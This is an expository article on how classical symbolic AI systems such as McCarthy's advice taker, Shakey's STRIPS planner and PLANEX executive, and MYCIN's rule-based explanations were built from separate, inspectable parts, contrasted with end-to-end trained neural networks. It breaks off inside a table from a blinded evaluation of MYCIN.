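# Modular design in classical symbolic AI and its replacement by end-to-end learned systems

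## What is classical symbolic AI, and what makes a system modular?

In symbolic artificial intelligence, programmers write down what a machine knows and the rules by which it reasons, in a form people can read. Researchers also call this approach classical AI or "good old-fashioned AI" (GOFAI). It dominated the field from the mid-1950s through the 1980s. Its programs proved theorems in logic, played board games, diagnosed infections and steered a robot, Shakey, around a set of rooms. Many of them consisted of separately written parts: a goal, a description of the world, a procedure for finding a plan, and routines for perceiving and acting.

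Most leading AI systems today are neural networks instead. Nobody writes their rules. A training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network's behaviour scores well, and the finished network has no part labelled "goal" or "plan". In the move from symbolic systems to neural networks, training replaced programmers as the source of behaviour, and systems stopped dividing into parts with separate jobs. Either of these two changes can happen without the other, though people often treat them as one. Explaining what people lost in their ability to understand and direct such machines therefore requires asking which change was responsible.

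### A trip to the airport

In December 1958 John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, presented a paper at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, England. McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed a program, the "advice taker", that would work out what to do from sentences people gave it. His example is a man sitting at his desk at home who needs to catch a plane. The program starts with five facts:

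- at(I, desk)
- at(desk, home)
- at(car, home)
- at(home, county)
- at(airport, county)

Each word is a symbol, a mark that stands for something. "Desk" stands for the desk, and "at" stands for the relation of being somewhere. The program also has rules, general statements that let it derive new facts from old ones. One rule allows walking between any two places in the home. Another allows driving between places in the county if the traveller is at the car. A third gives the effect of going to a place, which is being at that place. The facts and rules together form a world model, the system's internal description of its surroundings and of what its actions would change.

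The goal is another sentence in the same notation, want(at(I, airport)). Because the goal is explicit, anyone can read it, the rest of the program can use it, and a user can change the destination to another place in the county by replacing one word.

The program then reasons forward. The man is at the desk, and the desk and the car are both at home, so he can walk to the car. From there he can drive to the airport. These two steps in sequence achieve the goal, so the program deduces an instruction for the first step, do(go(desk, car, walking)). In McCarthy's design, the program carries out any such instruction it deduces. A part that finds such a sequence of actions is called a planner.

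A two-step plan is easy to find, but if a household offers ten possible actions at every moment, the planner has to search among ten billion different sequences of ten steps. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962), an economist who became one of the first AI researchers, used the example of a safe to show what makes such searches feasible. The safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about five hundred, because he can solve the dials one at a time. Symbolic programs relied on heuristics, rules of thumb about which paths look promising, to guide the search as the clicks do, although heuristics are sometimes wrong.

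McCarthy described a design but had no running program. He also left largely open how the advice taker would select the few relevant facts from everything it knew, which turned out to be much harder than the deduction.

### The claim that symbols are enough

Simon and his long-time collaborator Allen Newell turned this way of working into a hypothesis about intelligence in general. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols, combines them into larger expressions, and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. The definition also requires designation and interpretation. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. The system can interpret an expression, such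 as an instruction to walk to the car, if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out.

Newell and Simon published the physical symbol system hypothesis in March 1976: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." By "sufficient" they meant that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. By "necessary" they meant that anything that shows general intelligence, including a person, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. Their companion hypothesis was that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search. On this account, stating a problem means supplying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. For the problem of getting to the airport, the test is whether at(I, airport) is true, and the generator produces sequences of actions.

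Newell and Simon presented their hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false. They compared it to the germ theory of disease, a short, general claim that is useful because it guides research. For sufficiency, they cited twenty years of programs that did well at puzzles, games, scheduling and similar tasks. This is real evidence about those tasks, but applying it more broadly is extrapolation. For necessity, they cited psychological research in which programs imitated people who thought aloud while solving problems. They also cited the lack of competing theories, since behaviourism and Gestalt psychology were too vague to build anything from. That last argument would fail if someone built an alternative. A neural network with general intelligence would count against the claim of necessity, unless "symbol" were broadened to cover any number inside a computer, which would leave the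 hypothesis with very little content.

The philosopher John Haugeland introduced the label GOFAI about a decade later, in his book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985). He used it for the theory that the mind thinks intelligently by manipulating internal symbols, and he excluded commercial expert systems (programs that apply specialists' written rules) because they were not meant to model the mind. In a draft titled *Review of John Haugeland's "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy (1987) objected that the field rests only on the claim that computation can produce intelligent behaviour, and that how far human thought is digital is a question for psychologists and physiologists. He also complained that the book left out mathematical logic. Later writers mostly use GOFAI for symbolic AI as a whole, including expert systems.

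### What makes a part a module

A module is a part of a system that does one job and exchanges only defined information with the other parts. The agreed form of that information is the interface. For example, a camera routine might detect the car in the driveway and write at(car, home) into the advice taker's list of facts. The planner uses only that sentence from the camera. If an engineer replaced the camera with a phone call to a neighbour, the planner would run as before as long as it received the same sentence.

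Simon's 1962 paper makes the idea more exact with the example of a building whose outside walls are perfectly insulated. Inside, good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after several hours the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ from one another. After several days the whole building is at almost one temperature. The rate r(i, j) at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j, per degree of difference between them, is large when the two share a partition within a room, small when the wall of a room separates them, and zero when they do not touch. If these rates are arranged in a grid, with cubicles of the same room next to each other, the large rates fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every rate outside the blocks is smaller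 than some small number ε.

Simon called a system of this shape nearly decomposable. He concluded that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends only on their aggregate behavior in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the temperature of the whole building. The blog essay *Complex systems* (2011) equates near decomposability with what people now call modularity, meaning that one can treat a subsystem as a closed unit that works roughly the same whatever changes elsewhere.

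Simon's parable of two watchmakers illustrates the benefit to a builder. Each man makes watches of a thousand parts and often has to put down his work to answer the phone. One builds in stable sub-assemblies of about ten pieces, so he loses only a few pieces when he is interrupted. The other doesn't, so his unfinished watch falls apart completely. Simon estimated that if the chance of interruption is one in a hundred at each piece, the second man needs about four thousand times as long per watch.

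Near-decomposability is a matter of degree and depends on how strongly a system's parts affect each other. Drawing the system as labelled boxes does not establish it, and neither does writing the code by hand. Konrad Hinsen observes on his blog that the architecture Simon described is not common in software and that today's development tools seem not to support it.

Symbolic researchers also hoped that knowledge itself would be modular. People routinely use information from someone long dead who had no idea what it would be for, and McCarthy argued in his review that logic might let AI do the same. A fact like at(car, home) can be used in a plan to reach the airport and could equally be used in an insurance claim.

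### Networks, weights and end-to-end learning

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its basic unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple fixed function. Layers of these units feed one another, so that the network can take in the brightness of each pixel in a camera image and output, say, a steering angle. The idea is as old as symbolic AI, and one early network, the perceptron, was at the centre of a long dispute between supporters of the two approaches.

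Engineers usually set the weights by gradient descent. They choose a training objective, often a measure of error, and work out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and how steeply. Then they move every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

If a network has a single weight of 1 and multiplies its input by that weight, an input of 2 gives an output of 2. If the right answer is 6, the squared error is 16, and the slope of the error with respect to the weight is −16. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises to 1.8 and the output to 3.6, and the squared error falls to 5.76. Training a modern network repeats this process for billions of weights at once, on a vast number of examples.

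End-to-end learning trains the whole path from raw input to output. Engineers building a self-driving car could train one network to find lane markings and pass the result to a hand-written planner. That system would be modular, with one learned module. Or they could train a single network to turn pixels into steering angles, using one score for how closely it matches a human driver. Training adjusts every weight to improve that score, without requiring the network to produce a map of the lanes. Something like a map may still form inside the network, but no engineer has decided where it sits or what form it takes.

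The training objective also differs from a goal like want(at(I, airport)). The training procedure uses it to adjust the network's weights, but the finished network need not contain any representation of it.

### Two distinctions, four kinds of system

Whether a system is modular is a separate question from whether people wrote its behaviour or training produced it, and there are real machines of all four kinds.

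| | Modular | Undivided |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | The General Problem Solver (late 1950s), which kept its problem-solving method apart from the description of each task | Grey Walter's robot tortoise (1948), in which one small hand-wired circuit both followed light and worked its way around obstacles |
| Learned | Arthur Samuel's checkers program (from the 1950s), which learned the weights in its position-scoring part and kept a hand-written search | AlexNet (2012), an image-recognition network that its makers trained from pixels to labels on one objective |

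Some systems combine learned and hand-designed modules. In Samuel's checkers program, only the module that evaluated board positions learned. Samuel chose the features it weighed, such as the number of kings and control of the centre, and training determined only their relative importance. The program replayed master games and adjusted the weights until it predicted the moves that experts considered good.

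Researchers at the time recognized learning as a separate question. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1982) compiled a dated table of more than thirty disputes, with separate rows for "symbolic versus continuous systems" and "performance versus learning". In his account, the first dispute split AI from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, and the second split it from pattern recognition. Newell warned that he was a partisan and that his dates were rough. No row in the table is about modules, possibly because hardly anyone was arguing about them yet. Rodney Brooks's robots prompted that argument a few years later.

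### Four tests of a part

How much people can understand and direct a system depends on what they can do with its parts, and four tests cover most of these abilities.

A part is readable if people can understand what it means by looking at it, as they can with the sentence at(car, home). Visibility alone is not enough, because the individual weights in a large network are visible too, but a reader learns almost nothing from seeing one.

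One test of modularity is whether people can change a part without disturbing the rest, and it matters who is able to make the change. McCarthy's review gives a hard case from checkers, where one king can pin two opposing single men against the edge of the board. The resulting disaster may lie thirty moves ahead, too far for Samuel's program to search. A programmer could have added this to the code without much difficulty, but nobody could simply tell the program about it. McCarthy compared this to "education by brain surgery", because the teacher had to know the program's internals.

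In a modular system, people can trace a fault to a particular part. If the man walks out to an empty driveway, someone can check the list of facts and find the false one. Newell and Simon thought this was an advantage of computer science as a whole. They argued that programs are not "black boxes" and that people can find a flaw by looking inside after a few runs.

Verifying a system means establishing, before it acts, what it will do across a stated range of situations. For example, one might prove that a planner returns only sequences of actions that reach the goal. Such a proof assumes that the planner's model of the world is correct. If the model treats a man's car as available when it is at the repair shop, a plan to drive to the airport is valid under the model, but he will miss his flight.

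None of the four measures how well a system performs, and a design can do well on all of them and be useless.

### Timeline

- 1956: Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw's Logic Theorist proves theorems in formal logic.
- 1958: McCarthy presents the advice taker at Teddington.
- 1962: Simon publishes his account of nearly decomposable systems.
- 1966: The Stanford Research Institute begins work on Shakey.
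- 1976: The physical symbol system hypothesis appears in print.
- 1985: Haugeland coins "GOFAI".
- 1986: David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams show that backpropagation, an efficient way to compute the slopes for gradient descent, can train networks with several layers.
- 2012: AlexNet beats its rivals by a wide margin in the ImageNet image-recognition contest.

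## How did a robot with separate goal, model, planning and action parts work?

McCarthy's advice taker existed only on paper. From 1966 to 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California worked on Shakey, a physical robot with a similar design. Shakey's goal was a formula, its knowledge of its surroundings was a list of formulas, and separate programs made plans and carried them out. Researchers call this design sense-plan-act. Perception updates the world model, the planner uses the model to make a plan, and an executive carries out the plan.

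The first version of SRI's robot Shakey, finished in 1969, left planning to a general theorem prover called QA3. Raphael (1970) conceded in *Research and Applications* that this had become extremely inefficient in all but the most trivial situations. The team kept the vehicle but replaced the computer and rewrote the software. The 1971 version divided the work clearly enough that one can follow a single command from the keyboard to the wheels.

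In *Research and Applications*, the following year's report, Raphael, Duda and colleagues (1971) worked through such a command, to push a box in front of a door. They had planned the experiment but not yet run it, so they gave the results they expected. In *Shakey the Robot*, a collection drawn from the project's reports, Nilsson (1984) noted that the team later carried out the planned experiments and recorded them on film, evidently Stanford Research Institute's *Shakey* (1972). He gave no count of attempts or failures, so the task is good evidence of how the system worked but poor evidence of its reliability.

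### Five levels and one shared model

The bottom level was the vehicle, a wheeled platform three feet long and two feet wide. It carried a television camera, a range finder, a bar for pushing things, and wire "cat whiskers" that tripped a switch when they touched an obstacle. The computer was far too big to fit on the vehicle, so it sent commands by radio.

The layer above the vehicle consisted of low-level actions, which were short programs such as ROLL, TURN, PAN and SHOOT (which took a picture). A program could call for a roll of ten feet, but the roll would end early if a whisker touched something, so the program had to check afterwards where the robot was.

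The intermediate-level actions combined these into skills, such as going through a doorway or pushing a box. Each skill was a table that paired conditions with actions. The program checked the conditions in order, took the action for the first one that held, and started again from the top. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), a retrospective written partly by the robot's builders, reproduces the table for doorways. If the robot is directly in front of an open door, it drives through. If it is only near an open door, it lines itself up, and if it is near a door that may or may not be open, it takes a picture. If the door is closed, the routine reports failure. In every other case, the robot drives to a point near the door. A robot that drifted off course would line up again on the next pass through the table, without help from the levels above.

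The fourth level was the planner, STRIPS (the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver). The top level was the executive, PLANEX, which ran the plan and monitored the outcome.

The programs shared one world model, which held 170 formulas at the start of the task. Raphael and his colleagues thought this large by the standards of earlier problem-solving programs. A few of the formulas matter for blocking the door:

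- AT(ROBOT,7,5) gives the robot's position on the floor plan, in feet.
- INROOM(ROBOT,RUNI) places the robot in the room RUNI.
- INROOM(BOX2,RCLK) places box 2 in RCLK, the room with a clock on the wall.
- PUSHABLE(BOX2) means that the robot can push box 2.
- JOINSROOMS(DPDPCLK,RPDP,RCLK) means that the door DPDPCLK joins the computer room, RPDP, to the clock room.
- UNBLOCKED(DPDPCLK,RCLK) means that nothing obstructs this door on the clock-room side.
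- ROOMSTATUS(RMYS,UNKNOWN) marks RMYS, the "mystery room", as a place where unlisted objects may turn up.

The programs that analysed pictures were part of the actions that needed them, not a separate level, and they passed on what they found by adding formulas to the model. The model was the main interface between the parts, a global data structure that any routine could read and change. A mistake in one level could therefore affect the others, even though their code was separate. For example, if a vision routine recorded a box in the wrong place, the planner would plan as if the box were there.

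### From a typed command to a plan

The experimenter types "USE BOX 2 TO BLOCK DOOR DPDPCLK FROM ROOM RCLK". A language program called ENGROB converts the sentence into a goal formula, BLOCKED(DPDPCLK,RCLK,BOX2). STRIPS, which uses the formula rather than the English sentence, then has to find a sequence of actions that would make the formula true.

To do this it needs a description of what each action does. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, distinguished the routine that moves the robot from the operator that describes it. Executing the routine changes the world, while applying the operator changes only a copy of the model, which lets the planner try out an action without moving anything. The operator for blocking a door is:

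```
BLOCK(DX,RX,BX)

Preconditions:  INROOM(ROBOT,RX) ∧ INROOM(BX,RX)
                ∧ PUSHABLE(BX) ∧ UNBLOCKED(DX,RX)
                ∧ (∃RY) JOINSROOMS(DX,RX,RY)

Delete list:    AT(ROBOT,$1,$2)
                AT(BX,$1,$2)
                UNBLOCKED(DX,RX)
                NEXTTO(ROBOT,$1)
                NEXTTO(BX,$1)
                NEXTTO($1,BX)

Add list:       BLOCKED(DX,RX,BX)
                NEXTTO(ROBOT,BX)
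```

DX, RX and BX stand for a door, a room and a box. The preconditions, which must hold before the robot can act, are that the robot and the box are in the same room, the box is pushable, the door is clear on that side, and the door joins that room to some other room RY. The delete list contains the formulas that the action makes false or doubtful, and "$1" and "$2" stand for any value. For example, pushing the box makes the box's old coordinates wrong, whatever they were. The add list contains the formulas that become true.

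STRIPS chose among its operators by means-ends analysis, a method that came from Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver. The program compares the goal with the present state and picks an operator that would reduce the difference. If that operator has preconditions that don't yet hold, they become the next goal. For the blocked door, the chain can run like this:

1. The goal BLOCKED(DPDPCLK,RCLK,BOX2) is not true in the model, but BLOCK has a matching formula on its add list. Four of its five preconditions already hold. The fifth fails, because the robot is not in the clock room.
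2. INROOM(ROBOT,RCLK) becomes the new goal. The operator GOTHRUDR, which takes the robot through a door, would achieve it. If STRIPS tries DMYSCLK, the door from the mystery room, the robot has to be in the mystery room and next to that door.
3. GOTO2(DMYSCLK) would take the robot to the door, but only from inside the mystery room, so the planner needs a way to get the robot in there.
4. GOTHRUDR would work again, this time through the door DUNIMYS, which leads from RUNI, where the robot is now. The robot has to be next to DUNIMYS first.
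5. GOTO2(DUNIMYS) would put it there, and all the preconditions for that hold.

Having reached an operator that it can apply at once, STRIPS applies it to the model and works forward again. The result is a five-step plan:

```
GOTO2(DUNIMYS)
GOTHRUDR(DUNIMYS,RUNI,RMYS)
GOTO2(DMYSCLK)
GOTHRUDR(DMYSCLK,RMYS,RCLK)
BLOCK(DPDPCLK,RCLK,BOX2)
```

The search was more complicated than the list suggests. Four doors led into the clock room, and STRIPS could not determine in advance which would lead to a working plan, so it built a tree of alternatives. It still used a theorem prover, but only to check what held within a single state of the model, such as whether an operator's preconditions were met. In the first Shakey, the prover had searched for the proof and the plan at the same time.

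### What an operator leaves out

When STRIPS applies GOTO2(DUNIMYS) to the starting model, it deletes AT(ROBOT,7,5) and adds NEXTTO(ROBOT,DUNIMYS). The other 169 formulas stay the same under the STRIPS assumption that whatever an operator does not list remains unchanged.

Nilsson and Fikes adopted this assumption because the alternative was laborious. In an earlier planning system by Cordell Green, programmers had to write statements about everything an action does not affect, such as "if an object is at x and the robot goes from y to z, the object is still at x." After each imagined move, the program might then have to prove again that the object was still in its place. Researchers call the underlying difficulty the frame problem. The assumption makes these proofs unnecessary.

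The people who write an operator have to think of everything it changes. The published operators seem to miss one such change. PUSH moves a box to a given point in a room, but its delete list doesn't include BLOCKED. If the planner used PUSH to move box 2 away from the door, the formula BLOCKED(DPDPCLK,RCLK,BOX2) would stay in its copy of the model, and the planner would still treat the door as blocked. A separate operator, UNBLOCK, does make the correction, so the problem arises only if the planner moves the box with PUSH instead.

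### Noticing that a step has failed

Shakey's plans could fail during execution because its wheels slipped, its camera gave inaccurate distances, and people could move the boxes. To carry out a plan, PLANEX therefore needed a record of which facts each step depended on, as well as the order of the steps.

STRIPS supplied its plan in a triangle table. Each action in the plan has a row for the facts it needs and a column for the facts it adds. An extra column on the left holds facts from the starting model. An action can use only those starting facts and what earlier actions have added, so half of the grid stays empty and the table is triangular. If the second action adds a fact that the fourth needs, that fact appears with a mark beside it where the second action's column crosses the fourth action's row.

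From this table PLANEX can work out what must be true for the robot to start at any given step and still reach the goal. It needs every fact that the remaining steps rely on and won't produce themselves. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, called this set of facts a kernel. For the plan above, the kernels come to roughly this:

| If the model shows that... | PLANEX next runs |
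|---|---|
| box 2 is blocking DPDPCLK | nothing, because the task is complete |
| the robot is in the clock room | BLOCK |
| the robot is in the mystery room, next to DMYSCLK, and that door is clear | GOTHRUDR, through DMYSCLK |
| the robot is in the mystery room and DMYSCLK is clear | GOTO2(DMYSCLK) |
| the robot is in RUNI, next to DUNIMYS, and both doors on the route are clear | GOTHRUDR, through DUNIMYS |
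| the robot is in RUNI and both doors on the route are clear | GOTO2(DUNIMYS) |

Every row except the top one also requires box 2 to be pushable and in the clock room, and DPDPCLK to be clear on that side.

After each action, PLANEX looks for the highest row that holds and runs the action beside it. If everything goes well, this executes the plan in order. If a step fails and leaves the robot where it was, the same row still holds and PLANEX repeats the step. PLANEX can also skip steps. If the robot reached the clock room early and the model recorded this, PLANEX would go straight to BLOCK.

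The team made the robot's task harder in the planned experiment. The robot goes to the doorway DUNIMYS and takes a picture through it, because the contents of the mystery room are unknown. It finds the way clear and drives in. Someone then puts a box in front of DMYSCLK, the door it needs next. A vision routine called CLEARPATH detects that something is in the way. Another, OBLOC, works out the object's size and position, names it BOX3 and adds it to the model, along with BLOCKED(DMYSCLK,RMYS,BOX3). OBLOC also records the box as pushable, which the team admitted was perhaps optimistic.

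No row of the table holds now, because the robot has left RUNI and the door out of the mystery room is blocked. But PLANEX works from a version of the plan in which most of the names are blanks. The goal fixes only the door to be blocked, the room to block it from, and the box. The rest of the plan is to go from some room, through a second room, into the clock room, and then block the door. PLANEX finds another way to fill in the blanks, starting in the mystery room and going through the computer room. The robot enters the clock room by DPDPCLK, which is also the door it has to block, and then runs BLOCK. Another box is in the way of the push, so the pushing routine takes box 2 around it in two legs, without calling PLANEX or STRIPS.

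If PLANEX had found no way to fill in the blanks, it would have gone back to STRIPS for a new plan. Failures moved up from the action to the executive to the planner only as far as necessary. Kuipers and colleagues consider this error recovery critical because planning for a physical robot is very different from planning on paper.

PLANEX tested formulas against the model and had no other access to the world, so it could detect a failure only if some routine had recorded it there. The robot had a systematic way to correct errors in its own position. The model held an estimate of the error in the robot's coordinates, and programs increased it after every movement. When the estimate passed a set limit, a routine called LANDMARK took a picture of a nearby feature, such as a doorjamb, and corrected the coordinates. The robot checked less carefully for unexpected objects. The model listed the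 contents of every room but one as fully known, and the robot used this to decide where to take pictures. If a visitor had left a box in the clock room, the robot would probably have discovered it by touching it with its whiskers.

### Keeping a plan for later

STRIPS also stored the plan with its blanks as a single operator, which the team called a MACROP, short for "macro operation". Deciding which names to turn into blanks was not straightforward. Fikes and colleagues give the example of a robot that goes from room R1 through a door into R2 and pushes a box back into R1. If each name becomes a blank, the stored plan can only bring a box back to the room where the robot started, even though the same two steps could push the box into a third room.

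Their program therefore first gave every occurrence of a name in the leftmost column its own blank. It then repeated the proofs that each action's preconditions hold, and made two blanks match only where a proof required it. In the example, the room the robot enters has to be the room where the box is, but the room the robot came from and the room where the box ends up can be different.

STRIPS sometimes made a plan too general. A plan to push two boxes to different places became a plan with two blanks for boxes, and the same box could fill both. STRIPS would then have had a plan for putting one box in two places at once. The fix was to keep the first box's position on record only if the two boxes were different.

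To see whether stored plans helped, Fikes and colleagues ran STRIPS with and without them on five problems in the robot's environment of seven rooms and eight doors. For a problem that involved pushing three boxes together, stored plans cut the total time from 14 minutes 9 seconds to 4 minutes 37 seconds. For one that involved going through a closed door, they cut it only from 7 minutes 3 seconds to 6 minutes 34 seconds. STRIPS could solve the last problem, which needed eleven actions, only with stored plans, and took a little over nine minutes. The gains are real, but the test conditions were favorable. The researchers designed the sequence so that earlier plans would be useful in later problems, and they closed the doors to irrelevant rooms to narrow the search.

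### Rooms made for the camera

At the start of the project, the team decided not to do extensive research on visual pattern recognition. In their first report, issued in 1966 and excerpted in Nilsson's collection, they called perception probably one of the most important problems in designing such machines. But they argued that existing methods were good enough for an environment that would challenge the control programs, and that other people could work on vision in the meantime. They also ruled out articulated limbs and delicate grasping, because they wanted to spend their effort on planning and control.

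SRI prepared the rooms so that existing methods would be good enough. A description from the time of the first version, also in Nilsson's collection, calls the environment "real, but contrived". The objects were specially made rectangular blocks and wedges, painted a uniform red, grey or white. The team had first used black for contrast, but it reflected too little light for the range finder. Red looked dark to the camera and still reflected enough. They left the blocks unmarked and chose floor tiles with no markings that the camera could detect. Regularly spaced fluorescent lights and pale walls and floors removed nearly all shadows and kept the brightest part of the computer room at most about two and a half times as bright as the darkest. A dark moulding ran along the bottom of the walls. According to Kuipers and colleagues, the robot used it to correct the errors that built up as it tracked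 its position by counting the steps of its motors.

Even so, the team had to abandon its decision about vision. Kuipers and colleagues recall that very little usable technology turned out to exist, so the team had to start its own vision effort. Its results included an improved form of the Hough transform, a method of finding straight lines in images. According to the early description, perhaps the most important result was an appreciation of how complex vision becomes in the real world, and the team's first step towards a general capability was "very small indeed".

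The preparation limits what we can conclude from Shakey's success. The planner received a clean list of formulas largely because people had chosen suitable paint and tiles for the robot's surroundings. Rodney Brooks later made this central to his case against the whole design. Still, the boxes had real weight and the errors in position were real, so Shakey needed PLANEX, which a program that only simulated a robot would not have needed.

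### A different goal

After the first task, the team planned to type in a second one, to unblock the door DMYSCLK from the mystery room. ENGROB translates this into UNBLOCKED(DMYSCLK,RMYS). The robot is in the clock room, with box 2 against one door and box 3 behind another. STRIPS takes the first four steps of its stored plan, which lead from any room through a second into a third, and adds UNBLOCK at the end. PLANEX fills in the specific rooms, choosing a route through RRAM, a room with a ramp to the hallway. The robot then goes to the mystery room and moves the box away.

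Both tasks use the same vehicle software, low-level and intermediate-level actions, operators, STRIPS and PLANEX. For the second task, the experimenter supplies a new goal. The robot has also moved boxes and recorded the results in its model, and STRIPS has stored one more plan.

One can change the goal alone by returning to the starting situation and replacing a single character. If the goal is BLOCKED(DPDPCLK,RCLK,BOX1), the same five steps work, with box 1 in place of box 2 in the last one. If the goal is BLOCKED(DPDPCLK,RCLK,BOX0), no plan exists. Box 0 is also in the clock room and is slightly larger than the others, but the model lacks the formula PUSHABLE(BOX0), which BLOCK requires and no operator can add. If a programmer added that formula to the model, STRIPS could produce a five-step plan for box 0 too, even if the robot were too weak to move it.

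## What could people read, change and verify in symbolic systems?

Shakey's experimenters could change the robot's goal by typing a new sentence, because the planner took the goal as input, written as a formula. Other symbolic systems got their goals differently, and some gave users no control over them.

### Where the goal came from

Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) described the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they developed with Cliff Shaw. The user gave GPS its goal as part of the input. For the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, the user described the starting arrangement, the target arrangement and the legal moves. GPS itself contained nothing about rings, so a user who wanted them on a different peg changed only the target. The user also had to supply a table showing which moves reduce which kinds of difference from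 the target, and GPS's success depended heavily on the quality of that table. By 1969, George Ernst and Newell had run GPS on eleven kinds of small, self-contained problems, including simple integrals and the puzzle of getting missionaries and cannibals across a river.

MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics. Its top-level goal was in Rule 092, which *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) calls the goal rule. MYCIN first gathered information about the patient's cultures and current treatment, then decided which organisms needed treatment, considered others that might be present, and finally determined the best therapy. Doctors could enter a patient's case but could not change the goal. Programmers could change it, and one of them, William van Melle, removed all the medical rules to create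 EMYCIN, a general reasoning program. Other teams then added their own rules to EMYCIN, for example to interpret lung function tests.

MYCIN worked backwards. To apply a rule, it made each of the rule's conditions a subgoal and established whether it held by using other rules or asking the doctor.

Soar, which John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Newell developed in the 1980s, creates its own subgoals while working on a task that a person gives it. It repeatedly proposes possible steps and selects one. If its rules don't determine which step to take, it has reached an impasse, and it creates a subgoal to resolve it. It might try each step on a copy of the situation and compare the results. It then stores the outcome as a new rule so that the same impasse will not come up again. Anyone who inspects Soar's memory can find the subgoal and the impasse that produced it, even though no programmer wrote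 "choose between these two moves" as a goal.

Belief-desire-intention systems also keep a record of what they are committed to. They derive from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory that an intention is a commitment, which a person does not reconsider at every moment. The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky built at SRI, keeps separate lists of beliefs and goals, and a library of procedures written by people. Its intentions are the procedures it has adopted but not finished. One test application was handling faults in the space shuttle's thrusters. If a pressure reading drops during a routine check, PRS can suspend the check and start a procedure for leaks. Bryson's *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture* treats this mixture of central control and quick reaction as a strength, because an agent that only follows its plan may miss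 dangers and opportunities.

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990) gives a formal rule for when an agent should drop a goal. In the simplest version, the agent keeps a goal until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. A designer can therefore state in advance when the system should give up.

People decided what each system was ultimately for, but the system worked out many of the intermediate goals itself, in a form that people could inspect. "Hard-coded" is therefore a poor description of most of these systems' goals.

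### Asking MYCIN why

MYCIN had several hundred rules. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give this one as an example:

```
RULE009
PREMISE: ($AND (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)
               (SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS))
ACTION:  (CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)
```

CNTXT stands for the organism under consideration. If it is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strong evidence that it belongs to the genus Neisseria, which includes a common cause of meningitis. The number 800 represents a certainty factor of 0.8, the strength of belief in the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. When the conditions are uncertain, MYCIN multiplies their certainty by this factor, so conditions with a certainty of 0.5 would give a conclusion with a certainty of 0.4. If two rules support the same conclusion with factors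 x and y, the combined factor is x + y(1 − x), so factors of 0.8 and 0.4 give 0.88.

Few doctors could read the rule in this form. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule to help him debug the program. At the project's weekly meetings, the team realised that displaying the rule in English would partly justify MYCIN's questions to a doctor. The translation was feasible because the rules used only about sixty basic functions. Each function had an English template with blanks, so MYCIN could translate a new rule without anyone writing a description of it.

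Scott and colleagues show how a doctor could question MYCIN's reasoning during a consultation. MYCIN displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY instead of answering. The program then shows that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It also lists three established facts: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, Rule 037 would give strong evidence (0.8) that the organism is one of the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. A second WHY leads one level up, to Rule 003, which uses the category to identify the organism.

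The doctor can also use HOW to go back down the chain of reasoning. If the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative, it cites Rule 027, which supported that conclusion at 0.8 and the alternative, anaerobic, at 0.2. If the doctor asks how it established that the organism is gram-negative, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis can therefore trace it to a particular rule or a mistaken answer.

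These explanations are reliable about which rules MYCIN tried. MYCIN built them from a record of those rules, including the ones that failed and the condition on which each failed, rather than generating a plausible account afterwards.

### A blinded test against specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) found no sign that MYCIN had to perform worse to offer such explanations, though people might accept that trade-off. The study tested how well MYCIN chose drugs for meningitis when the laboratory had not yet identified the cause. An earlier trial on blood infections had been hard to interpret because the judges disagreed about the best treatment and might have been biased by knowing which advice came from the program.

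For the new trial, a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods selected ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. Five infectious-disease specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each wrote prescriptions from the same case summaries that the team used to run MYCIN. The researchers added the treatment that each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all one hundred prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the rater considered it either equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

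| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to a majority of raters, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
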